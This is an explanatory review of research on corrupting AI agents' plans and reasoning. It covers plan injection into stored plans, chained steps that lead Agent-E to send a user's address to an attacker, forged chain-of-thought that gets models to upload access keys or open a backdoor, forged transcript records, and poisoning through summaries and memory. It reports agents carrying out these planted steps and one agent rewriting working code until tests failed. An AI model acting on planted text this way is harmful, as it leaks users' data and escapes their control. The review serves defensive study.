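# When an AI agent carries out a corrupted plan as its own

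## How an agent forms a plan, and how a plan is corrupted

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or an email program, that turn the text it produces into actions. Most tasks people give an agent take many actions, and the steps the agent intends to take are its plan. Some agents write the plan as a numbered list, while in others it exists only in the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

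Plan corruption happens when an outside party alters an agent's plan or reasoning, or the material the agent builds them from, and the agent then acts against its user's intent. It may leak a file or recommend a product nobody asked about, in the same way that it carries out its proper work. Several researchers attribute this behaviour to the agent mistaking the altered plan for its own. Whether they are right depends partly on what "its own" can mean for a program that keeps no memory between steps, so this section first describes how an agent forms a plan.

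### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents simply as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. An ordinary program called the harness combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text. This text is the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The harness sends the context to the model. The model writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then either a final answer or a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the context and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until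 the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

The model keeps nothing between these calls. In Codex, every request carries the full conversation, so the second request contains all of the first, followed by the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the guide to the text format of its downloadable gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model notes in its chain of thought that it needs the weather function, and calls it. The developer must then pass that note back to the model with the weather report so that the model can continue its reasoning. After a final answer, the developer should normally discard the chain of thought.

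So an agent knows its plan only by reading it again. During a long task, when the conversation nears the maximum context length, the harness replaces it with a summary. Agents also keep to-do lists and notes in files outside the context. Anthropic describes an agent playing a Pokémon game that reads its own notes after each reset and continues a training session lasting hours. Anyone who edits those notes between two calls has edited the plan, and the model has no private copy to compare them with. It can only check the plan against the rest of the context, especially the user's request.

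### Planning one step at a time, and planning ahead

Many agents choose only their next step. This design is usually called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes the next thought. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts it with a two-part design. A planner, usually a strong model, writes the full list of steps before any work starts. An executor, which may be a smaller model or plain code, then carries them out one by one. If a step fails, some systems let the planner change the remaining steps, which is called replanning.

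Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, studied two web agents that plan differently. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the user's goal and the record so far. Agent-E has a planner that splits the request into subtasks and a second model that operates the browser. After each subtask, the planner rereads the plan, compares it with the progress so far, adjusts it if necessary and gives the next instruction.

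All twelve models tested in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did worse when they had to produce a complete plan in one go than when they predicted only the next few actions from a record of the task so far. The share of correct plans fell only from 77.4% to 74.5% for GPT-5, but from 57.6% to 19.5% for GPT-4o. The two tests used different tasks, though a matched comparison on 300 shared cases also showed a gap. Designers accept the lower accuracy partly for security. A ReAct agent forms each new thought after reading whatever the last web page contained, but web pages cannot add steps to a plan that was finished before the agent opened any of them. Replanning removes some of that protection if the planner reads what the tools return.

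Agents often depart from a plan in their context. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, which wrote plans for web, coding and simulated household tasks. A ReAct executor running on the same model then received the plan as text, with nothing to enforce it. A run counted as faithful if it contained all the checkable steps in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the web benchmark Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps.

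The model had just written these plans, and they had not been tampered with, yet the agents still dropped or reordered steps. It therefore seems unlikely that an agent carries out a planted step simply because it does whatever its plan lists. The comparison is limited, however, because a run fails Oota and colleagues' test if it misses any step, while an attacker may need the agent to carry out only one.

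### Role tags

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The stream contains the system's instructions, the user's request, the contents of web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role tags divide the stream by marking the source of the text that follows, and the paper spells out how the model should treat the text under each tag. Text under a user tag comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Text under a tool tag is material to use but never to obey. The assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. Reasoning models have a further tag for the chain of thought, and they should act on its conclusions.

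A tag is only as reliable as the software that writes it. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, the application sets the role of every message, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. Some systems protect part of the record. Codex sends earlier reasoning back as an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers decrypt, which presumably stops someone with access to the user's files from writing new reasoning into it. Bolin presents the encryption as a way to serve customers who want no data stored. The plan itself isn't protected this way, because Codex updates it through an ordinary tool call, whose contents are readable.

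The *Model Spec* also gives assistant messages no authority. They rank with tool results and quoted text, below any instruction from the company, the developer or the user. An agent's earlier reasoning therefore may not overrule the user, but the agent still has to trust it to some extent, or it would need to work everything out afresh at each call. A planted step that contradicts the request should therefore fail, while one that seems to extend the request should do much better. This assumes that the model goes by the tags, but Ye and colleagues found that it often goes by the style of the text instead, a failing they call role confusion.

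### A context with one part changed

The notation of Patlan and colleagues makes it possible to say exactly what an attacker touches. They write the context of an agent such as Agent-E as

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*, *P*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* outside data, *k* fixed knowledge, *h* the history and *P* the plan. The model assigns a probability to each possible action *a* given *c*, and the agent takes the most probable one. The action changes the world and the record, which gives the next context: *c*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ). An attacker inserts some text δ, of limited size, into one of the components. For an attack on the plan, the corrupted context is

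*c*\* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*, *P* ⊕ δ)

with ⊕ standing for insertion. The other attacks put δ somewhere else.

| Component | What it holds | In a search for a recipe | Attacks that change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | the user's prompt | the request | forged reasoning in a user's message |
| *d* | outside data | search results, recipe pages | forged reasoning in a web page; forged facts |
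| *k* | fixed knowledge, including system instructions and worked examples | how to use the browser | poisoned examples |
| *h* | history, including memories of past interactions | pages visited so far | poisoned memories |
| *P* | the plan | the list of steps | a step planted in the stored plan; a malicious agent rewriting a team's plan |

(To poison a memory or a set of examples is to plant harmful records there, which the agent later consults.)

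Because *F* feeds every action back into the context, δ rarely stays where the attacker put it. A false statement in *d* can lead the model to write a bad step into *P*, and carrying out that step leaves a trace in *h*. The agent's own actions then spread the damage without further action by the attacker.

The notation records where the attacker's text sits and leaves out what the model takes it for. That matters for forged reasoning, which arrives in *p* or *d* and works, on Ye and colleagues' account, because the model treats it as something it thought earlier. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, have a way to express this. They describe an attack as an approximate equality between two calls to the model. In the best-known attack, indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the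 output is nearly the same as if that text had stood among the real instructions. If *M* is the model, forged reasoning in a web page fits the same form:

*M*(*p*, *d* ⊕ δ, *k*, *h*, *P*) ≈ *M*(*p*, *d*, *k*, *h* ⊕ δ, *P*)

Choi and colleagues also divide outside data into a trusted part, such as the sender's address that a mail service fills in, and an untrusted part, such as the body of the email. Forged facts are untrusted data that the model treats as trusted, so the instructions and the plan can stay as the user would want them.

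### From a recipe to an address

One of Patlan and colleagues' attacks on Agent-E shows the whole sequence. The user wants a recipe, and an attacker who is after the user's home address can write to the place where the agent stores its plan.

1. The context holds the user's request. The planner writes a plan: search for the dish, open a good recipe, report it to the user.
2. The attacker adds steps to the stored plan. The agent should find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and send the details to an outside website.
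3. On the next call the planner reads the request and the longer plan together, and orders the search.
4. The recipe comes back and joins the context. The planner compares its progress with the plan and finds steps left to do.
5. The agent searches for restaurants, which goes beyond the request but looks helpful.
6. It looks up the address, since distance depends on it. The address is now in the context.
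7. It sends the address to the attacker's website.
8. It gives the user the recipe.

The attack relies on the restaurants here. When the researchers planted only an instruction to send the address, Agent-E's planner compared it with the request and rejected it. Chains of this kind, however, succeeded in roughly half of the trials targeting private data.

This is an inserted plan, because somebody else wrote the steps and put them where the agent reads its own. The same address can leak through an induced plan, which the model writes itself because someone has manipulated its inputs. For example, someone could leave the stored plan alone and put a false notice on a recipe page saying that the site releases the full recipe only to people who enter a delivery address. The planner reads the notice, replans, and adds a step to fill in the form. Steps 6 and 7 follow as before.

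A log of the model's outputs, kept where the attacker cannot reach it, would expose the inserted plan, because the model never produced the extra lines. It would not expose the induced plan, because the model did write every step and the role tag is accurate. Detecting that plan requires provenance, a record kept outside the model of where each piece of data came from, which would show that the new step came from a stranger's web page. Only inserted plans can test the claim that agents obey a plan because they mistake it for their own. An induced plan is the agent's own in any ordinary sense, so the agent has made no mistake about who wrote it.

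### Failures with no attacker

An agent can also send an address to a stranger without outside interference, because of a hallucination, a reasoning error or the model's own bad aims. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model produces on its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to training and grading that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. A reasoning error is a fault in how the steps fit together. For plans, Sun and colleagues define this as invalid causal dependencies, illogical order, missing prerequisites or circular reasoning. A model's own bad aims are goals it pursues that came neither from anyone entitled to instruct it nor from an outsider, such as the self-preservation and resource hoarding that OpenAI forbids in the *Model Spec*.

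Other sources divide these cases differently. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) counts logically flawed plans as "reasoning hallucinations", which merges the first two categories. The *Model Spec* puts both being misled by a third party and misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", and keeps execution mistakes separate.

The result for the user in the example is the same whether an attacker caused it or the agent made its own mistake. The agent might have invented a web address for a real restaurant (a hallucination), or sent the details before checking whether the user wanted a table at all (a reasoning error). A list of its actions would look much the same in each case, so experimenters who want to attribute the result to an attacker run the same task with and without the attacker's text.

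## A step planted in a web agent's stored plan

The recipe attack is one of a series of experiments in which Patlan and colleagues wrote text into the stored context of Browser-use and Agent-E and counted how often the agents acted on it. They call the attack plan injection when the target is a stored plan. It tests obedience to a plan fairly directly, because the attacker's steps are stored where the agent looks for its own earlier decisions. Agent-E carried out some kinds of planted steps in nearly every run and others in none, so it was not simply doing whatever it found in the plan.

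### The two agents and the attacker

Browser-use chooses one step at a time and has no stored plan to attack, so the researchers planted their text in its record of past steps. Agent-E keeps nothing from past sessions that an attacker could rewrite, but it stores the plan for the current task, and its planner rereads that plan after every subtask. The researchers added steps to the planner's first plan and did not tamper with it again. GPT-4o chose the actions in Browser-use and wrote the plans in Agent-E, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini operated the browser.

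The attacker could not change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues describe this as the weakest form of the attack. But in one of their two tests, the attacker could read the stored context as well as write to it, and a language model composed each planted text after reading the agent's record up to that point, including the request.

### Unrelated, related and chained steps

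An unrelated step gives the attacker's order without connecting it to the task. In the middle of a recipe search, for example, it might instruct the agent to send the user's address to an outside site. A related step ties the order to the topic, such as an instruction to recommend a particular grocery delivery app for the ingredients. Chained steps lead from the task to the attacker's goal through something useful, and each step provides a reason for the next, as the nearby restaurants provided a reason to look up the address.

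When Agent-E's planner checks the plan against the request, it drops an unrelated step, such as sending someone an address during a recipe search. Steps planted as a chain often pass, because each follows from the one before. The planner appears to be checking relevance, which does not establish whether the user has allowed a step, and a good enough chain can make almost any action relevant.

The researchers built two benchmarks. The first tested only Agent-E, with four goals for the attacker: a wrong answer to a factual question, a particular opinion, an advertisement, and the theft of private data. Each goal had 15 examples, and the agent ran each example five times. The second tested both agents on 45 real-website tasks from WebVoyager, an existing benchmark. In these tasks, the attacker's goal was always to send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site.

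| Agent and attacker's goal | Unrelated step | Related step | Chained steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-E, opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | not tested |
| Agent-E, wrong fact | 0% | 18.7% | not tested |
| Agent-E, advertisement | – | 78.7% | not tested |
| Agent-E, private data (first benchmark) | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Agent-E, private data (WebVoyager) | – | 20.6% | 46% |
| Browser-use, private data (WebVoyager) | 19% | 31% | 63% |

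(A dash marks a rate that the paper shows only in a chart.)

Opinion questions were by far the easiest target. An attacker could even get Agent-E to name Rebecca Black's song "Friday" as the most influential tech product. A question about which country has the most people is a harder target, because the model can already answer it correctly and the agent can confirm the answer online. A planted step seems to fail when something else in the context or in the model's own knowledge contradicts it, and on a matter of taste there may be nothing that does.

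The paper's summary reports that chained steps increased privacy attack success by 17.7%. That is a rise of 17.7 percentage points, from 35.6% to 53.3%, or about half in relative terms. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because there were only 15 examples and the gap amounts to fewer than three of them. The 35.6% rate also can't come from 75 runs, since no whole number of successes gives it, although both rates would fit 45 runs. The WebVoyager results are better evidence for chaining, which more than doubled the success of related steps on both agents.

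### Defences against prompt injection

Plan or memory injection and ordinary prompt injection from a web page each succeeded more than 80% of the time against both agents as their developers shipped them. Patlan and colleagues then added two defences. One wrapped everything from the web in tags and told the model to treat it as data, and the other put safety rules in the system prompt. On Agent-E, prompt injection then succeeded much less often, but chained steps planted in the plan still succeeded in 46% of attempts.

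The tags could hardly have helped, because the plan does not come from the web and so is not wrapped in them. The paper concludes that the defences stop prompt injection but not plan injection. That is a little too strong, since a fall from over 80% to 46% is substantial. The safety rules presumably caused that fall.

The paper uses the figure "up to 3x" for two different comparisons. In its summary, the figure compares the success rate of plan injection with that of comparable prompt-based attacks. In its list of contributions, the figure compares chained steps with unrelated ones, and the workshop abstract by Patlan and colleagues also compares steps that fit the task with steps that do not. The reported rates support the comparison between kinds of step, since chained steps succeeded 63% of the time on Browser-use and unrelated steps 19%, a factor of 3.3. The comparison with prompt injection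 cannot hold for the undefended agents, where both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. It could hold for the defended Agent-E if prompt injection's success rate fell to about 15%, but the text doesn't give that rate.

The experiments don't show whether the planner takes the planted steps for its own. The researchers tried to write steps so plausible that the planner might think "it would have come up with such a plan", but they did not run the obvious control, which is to attribute the same steps in the plan to someone else. Unrelated steps failed, so being in the plan is not enough to make the planner follow a step. The success of chained steps is what we would expect whether the planner mistook them for its own or found them reasonable without knowing who wrote them.

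On the first fifth of the WebVoyager tasks, the researchers also measured how similar the steps were in meaning to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. Chained steps stayed fairly close to the user's task and came closer to the attacker's goal than related steps did. These measurements describe what a successful text looks like, but they don't show which of the two explanations is right either.

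### Who can write to the plan?

Patlan and colleagues argue that an agent's context is often stored in poorly protected places, such as unencrypted files on the user's machine, third-party cloud services, or storage that a compromised browser extension can reach. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who can edit a stored plan has already broken in and has simpler ways to steal an address. They cite a publicly accessible database of the Chinese company DeepSeek that exposed chats and access keys, and earlier attacks on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents, through its stored history.

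The reply works better for agents with long-lived records than for Agent-E. Agent-E's plan exists only while a task is running, so the attacker would have to reach it during that task, and a leaked store of old chats would not help. How much the attacker gains also depends on how they reach the plan. A malicious browser extension may be able to read the user's address from a web page, in which case editing the plan adds little. A cloud service that stores context normally cannot run commands on the user's computer, so an attacker who gets in through one gains a new ability by editing the plan of an agent that can.

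In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They wrote a forged record into the saved transcript of a session. When the session resumed, each program loaded the record as a message from the user, in eight runs out of eight. The programs ignored records in the wrong format but did not check where correctly formatted ones came from. Codex encrypts earlier reasoning, but this does not prevent the forgery, because the record is presented as a user message. Li and colleagues told the vendors, but they sided with the objection and judged that this was not an exploit because it requires write access to the user's files. They tested whether the programs would load the record, not how often a model would follow it.

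Some attackers can get that access without breaking in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill, an add-on that users install to teach an agent a task, can write into the instruction files that coding agents read at startup. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) lists plugins with permission to write to memory, memory stores shared by several users, and insiders as ways in. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for the personal agent OpenClaw, puts the attacker's text in a team's to-do list of the kind found in a shared folder. But the agent reads that list as a document, so the test resembles indirect prompt injection more than an attack on the agent's plan.

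An attacker could also plant a step in a plan file, because tools such as Cursor and Claude Code can save a plan for the developer to edit or approve. If the developer adds the file to a shared code repository, other people and their agents can read it. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 repositories and found 85 plan files in ten of them, including 66 in a single repository. They looked only in the tools' own plan folders and could not count plans that stayed on developers' machines. Even so, an attacker hoping to edit shared plans would currently find few targets.

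The best answer to the objection is that an attacker can avoid needing access to storage by using the summary that the harness substitutes for a long conversation. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding harnesses prepare conversations for summarising. Five of them first convert the conversation to plain text, replacing each message's role tag with a written label. A web page can contain the same label, so a forged user message looks the same as a real one after the conversion. On these five harnesses, a forged approval entered the summary as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs. This never happened on the other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, which keep the role outside the text.

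Keeping the roles separate solves only part of the problem. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex both place their summaries in the part of the context reserved for the user's request. Claude Code's summary described a planted instruction as one the agent had declined. When the attacker instead planted only a bank account for the rent, every summary that kept it presented it as the landlord's real account. The attacker's details then appeared in 55 of 80 policies generated for the user's next request, compared with 9 of 79 when the attacker had planted an instruction.

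The objection is therefore strong against the Agent-E experiment as the researchers staged it, but much weaker against attacks on stored context in general. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a defence that seals an agent's stored state and detects changes made outside the normal workflow. This should catch someone who edits a file directly, but a summary that the harness itself wrote from poisoned material would presumably carry a valid seal.

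### Stored plans and instructions in newer agents

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Patlan and colleagues found early signs that stronger reasoning models would resist the attack better. But the basic design is still in use. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding harness that keeps the plan outside the conversation and inserts the current version before every call to the model. If an attacker altered that plan once, the model would receive the altered version at each later call until the agent updated it.

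Newer models still carry out planted steps. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), one step planted in the plan succeeded in 26% to 58% of runs on five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate set of runs that also included open models, the rate was 48.3%. Instructions in tool results succeeded in only 1.8% of runs. Location alone may not explain the gap, because the attacker's texts differed between the two places and the experiment put the planted step back after every replanning. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *PEAR* that attacks on agents like Agent-E succeed more often at the planner than at the executor.

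Dabirsiaghi compared a forged instruction with a real one, which the Agent-E experiments did not do. He gave a fresh agent a summary and a task that required editing a particular file. The agent's plan avoided the file in 98% of runs when the user had put it off limits, in 92% when an attacker had planted the restriction, and in 6% when there was no restriction. An attacker could plant such a restriction to keep a code review away from a file that contains a backdoor.

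Forged approvals to download and run a program also worked as often as genuine ones. With either kind, the agent ran the program in all five trials in a short session and in two of five in a long one. In complete live sessions on one harness, the attack worked about half the time. In those sessions the agent had often inspected the suspicious page beforehand, and the summary included its doubts alongside the forged approval. The agent never ran a program that would have stolen passwords or keys, even when it cited the approval as fact. These agents took the planted text for the user's words, so an agent can act on planted text without mistaking it for its own.

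The success rate of planted text varies greatly between models. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 60 attacks on the stored memory and configuration of OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's computer. The attacker had no prior access to the machine and worked through emails, documents or skills. The attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with GPT-5.1-Codex and 10% with Claude Opus 4.6. A security-hardened version of OpenClaw audits its memory and can restore earlier copies, but the success rate of the attacks these features should stop fell by only about one percentage point on average across five models.

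An attack's success also depends on the attacker's goal. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, put malicious guidance into project instruction files to make agents write insecure code. Across 36 tasks with Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. This goal is harder to achieve than a single action, because the code has to pass its tests and still contain a security hole. Agents that recognised the file as an attack still sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

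Instruction files can strongly affect an agent's behavior even without an attacker. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI with instruction files that no longer matched the project. Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex in 0.8%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to agree with the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. One added sentence raised the shares to 94.4% and 88.3%, and Codex stopped rewriting the code. The file's apparent author had not changed, which suggests that the agents had followed the file mainly because nothing in their instructions ranked the code above it.

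## Forged reasoning that a model takes for its own

Unlike Patlan and colleagues, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell varied who seemed to have written the planted text. In the experiments behind their account of role confusion, they placed text imitating a model's chain of thought in a user's message or a web page. In the chat tests, they compared this text with a version that made the same argument in ordinary prose. The models usually complied with the imitation and usually refused the ordinary version. The researchers call this attack chain-of-thought forgery, though an older name for it is thought injection.

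### Forgeries in chats and web pages

To make a forgery, Ye and colleagues gave a second language model a harmful request and samples of the target model's reasoning. The second model wrote a passage in the same style, concluding that an invented policy permitted the request. Without refining the passage, the researchers attached it to the request and sent both as one message. They did this for each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark.

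| Model | Harmful answers without forged reasoning | With forged reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| MiniMax-M2 | – | 74% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | – | 84% |
| GLM-4.6 | – | 92% |

(A dash marks a rate that the paper doesn't give.)

The six OpenAI models averaged about 60%. gpt-oss and o4-mini did worse than the GPT-5 family, possibly because OpenAI had trained them to reason explicitly about safety policies before answering, which is the kind of reasoning the forgeries imitate. The Kimi-K2-Instruct result fits the theory less well, because that model answers without a separate reasoning stage and so has no obvious reasoning of its own to confuse with the forgery.

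In these chats the user is the attacker, which makes the attack a jailbreak. The agent test is closer to plan corruption because the user is innocent. An agent with a command-line shell had to summarise a web page, and its folder contained a file of access keys. The researchers hid text in 100 Wikipedia pages. One version of the text contained a fake user command to upload the file, and the other contained the same kind of command followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it. The attack counted as successful if the agent tried to upload the file.

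The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of runs on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the extra paragraph, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent noted that it should not upload secrets but then uploaded the file.

The agent test had no version that gave the same justification in ordinary prose, so on its own it can't show whether the agents responded to the reasoning style or to having a justification at all. The chat experiments separate these two explanations.

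### Bad arguments in the right style

Ye and colleagues also replaced the plausible policies in their forgeries with absurd ones, such as that a request was permissible because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. A model that treated the passage as a claim by the user should have found the absurd version much less convincing.

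They also had the second model rewrite each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its content. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a drop on every model. The same absurd arguments therefore worked about six times as often when written in the target model's own reasoning style.

The rewriting changed more than the apparent author, because the instructions also asked for less repetition and less unusual terminology. The new passages may therefore have been less insistent as well as less like reasoning. Narrower edits make this less of a concern. When the researchers replaced only the phrase "The user", which is typical of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the success rate on that model fell from 61% to 42%, even though the argument was intact.

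These results still have two possible explanations. The model might treat the forged reasoning as its own, or it might have learned to comply after any text that looks like a policy discussion, without representing whose discussion it is. Ye and colleagues examined the model's internals to try to distinguish between them.

### How role probes work

A role probe is a small classifier that estimates which role a model assigns to each token. Ye and colleagues trained theirs in three steps.

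1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one inside the tags for each role: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool.
2. They ran the copies through the model and recorded each token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer of the network.
3. At each layer, they trained a classifier to tell from the hidden state alone which tags surrounded the token.

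If *h*ₜ is the hidden state of token *t*, the classifier learns a list of weights *w*ᵣ and a constant *b*ᵣ for each role *r*, and computes

*P*(*r* | *h*ₜ) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h*ₜ + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h*ₜ + *b*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the roles *s*. CoTness is this probability for the chain-of-thought role, and Userness is the same for the user role. All five copies contain the same words, so the classifier can't learn what reasoning usually sounds like. The researchers also added random filler so that a token's position would not give its role away. CoTness should therefore measure only the effect of the reasoning tags.

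They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's text and the final answers stayed at 5% or below. After they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness. Reasoning-like style had moved the hidden states in the same direction as the reasoning tags do, and the user tags did little to counter it.

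Forged reasoning showed the same pattern. In the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning, perhaps because imitations exaggerate its typical features. After the full rewrite, the forgeries averaged 29%, and the probe mostly classed them as user text.

Across 626 attempts, half with the original forgeries and half with rewritten versions, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Two clusters could produce most of this rise, even if success doesn't increase smoothly with role confusion. The rewritten forgeries have low CoTness and succeed about 10% of the time, while the originals have high CoTness and, on this model, succeeded more than 80% of the time in the main chat test. The narrower edits are better evidence because they fall between these clusters.

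| Edit to the forgery | CoTness | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical word pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into normal sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Success never rises as CoTness falls. The table is supposed to cover only gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% in its top row is the average for all six models. Ye and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

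### What a probe can show about belief

Ye and colleagues write that the model believes the forgery is its own reasoning. Their probes support a narrower claim, because CoTness depends on a few weighted sums of the hidden state, and two states can have the same CoTness while differing in many other ways. The model may still hold information about the real tag that the probe doesn't detect. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that tags and style produce "the same" internal feature only in the sense that their linear projections overlap. The probe also divides its probability among only the roles it was trained on, which don't include "someone imitating my reasoning".

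The experiments also do not show that the state the probe measures causes the model to comply. When the researchers changed the text, CoTness and success moved together, but style might affect each separately. Ye and colleagues do not report two stronger tests. One would raise or lower CoTness inside the network without changing the words. The other would put the same forgery under the genuine reasoning tag and check whether the model behaves as it does when the forgery arrives in a web page.

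The evidence also covers few models. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. On all four, text in a user's style kept a Userness of 76–88% even inside tool tags. But the results linking CoTness to success come from gpt-oss-20b. They later wrote that a clearly separable reasoning role is less common among models and that gpt-oss-20b separates all roles especially well. The evidence about a model's "own" thoughts therefore comes from a model on which the method works unusually well. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such a probe on GPT-5.

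Even so, the probe was trained without any examples of attacks, and it predicted their success from the input alone. It also predicted the success of ordinary injected commands. The researchers put one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which included a statement that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role stated in the wrapper. "Belief" seems a fair shorthand here if it means an internal state that a real role tag normally produces and that is associated with the model acting on the text.

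Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Their version measured how much injected text resembled a system message, so it tests role confusion in general and not forged reasoning. They report the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. For successful attacks, this was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. A detector that picks up suspicious wording would not be expected to detect successful attacks better than failed ones, and two of the other methods they tested detected the failed ones better.

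The best predictor of success, though, was how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's task, a measure that scored 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Role confusion may be one reason for that shift, but Gupta and Tembey did not test this.

Probes trained on real attacks can learn shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen3-8B that was trained only on attacked runs. It separated its standard test data perfectly in familiar applications but also flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes. Ye and colleagues' design rules out this kind of shortcut by keeping the words constant and varying only the tags.

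### Reasoning copied from the target model

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested thought injection on larger open models, MiniMax-M2.5 with 230 billion parameters and GLM-5.2 with 750 billion. The user asked an agent to summarise a business document that contained the attacker's text. In one attack, the attacker tried to make the agent open a connection through which the attacker could run commands on the agent's machine and read secrets. In the other, the attacker tried to make the agent download a code repository, add a backdoor and upload the result.

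The researchers wrote each task in a user's voice, as a hidden security exercise. Then they openly asked each model to do the tasks and copied the reasoning it wrote. They tested each model's reasoning on that model and on the other one, and ran every text with and without fake reasoning tags around it. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. A person read every transcript and counted only attacks the agent completed from start to finish.

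| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| User's voice | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

(Each cell gives the success rate for the remote connection, then for the backdoor.)

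No agent completed either task when the text was in a user's voice. MiniMax-M2.5 completed them in up to half of the runs when the text was written as the model's own reasoning inside tags. GLM-5.2 was much harder to attack, and its only substantial result, 16%, also came from this format.

Averaged across conditions, about 75% of the agents' final answers didn't tell the user about the copied reasoning, compared with 4% for the user's voice. MiniMax-M2.5 didn't mention its own tagged reasoning in 71% of answers on the connection task and 68% on the backdoor. Failing to mention the text does not always mean that the attack worked. GLM-5.2 never mentioned its own tagged reasoning on the connection task but carried out the attack in only 16% of those runs. In the rest, it seems to have ignored the strange text and summarised the document. In either case, a user who saw only the summary would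 not have learned of the attack.

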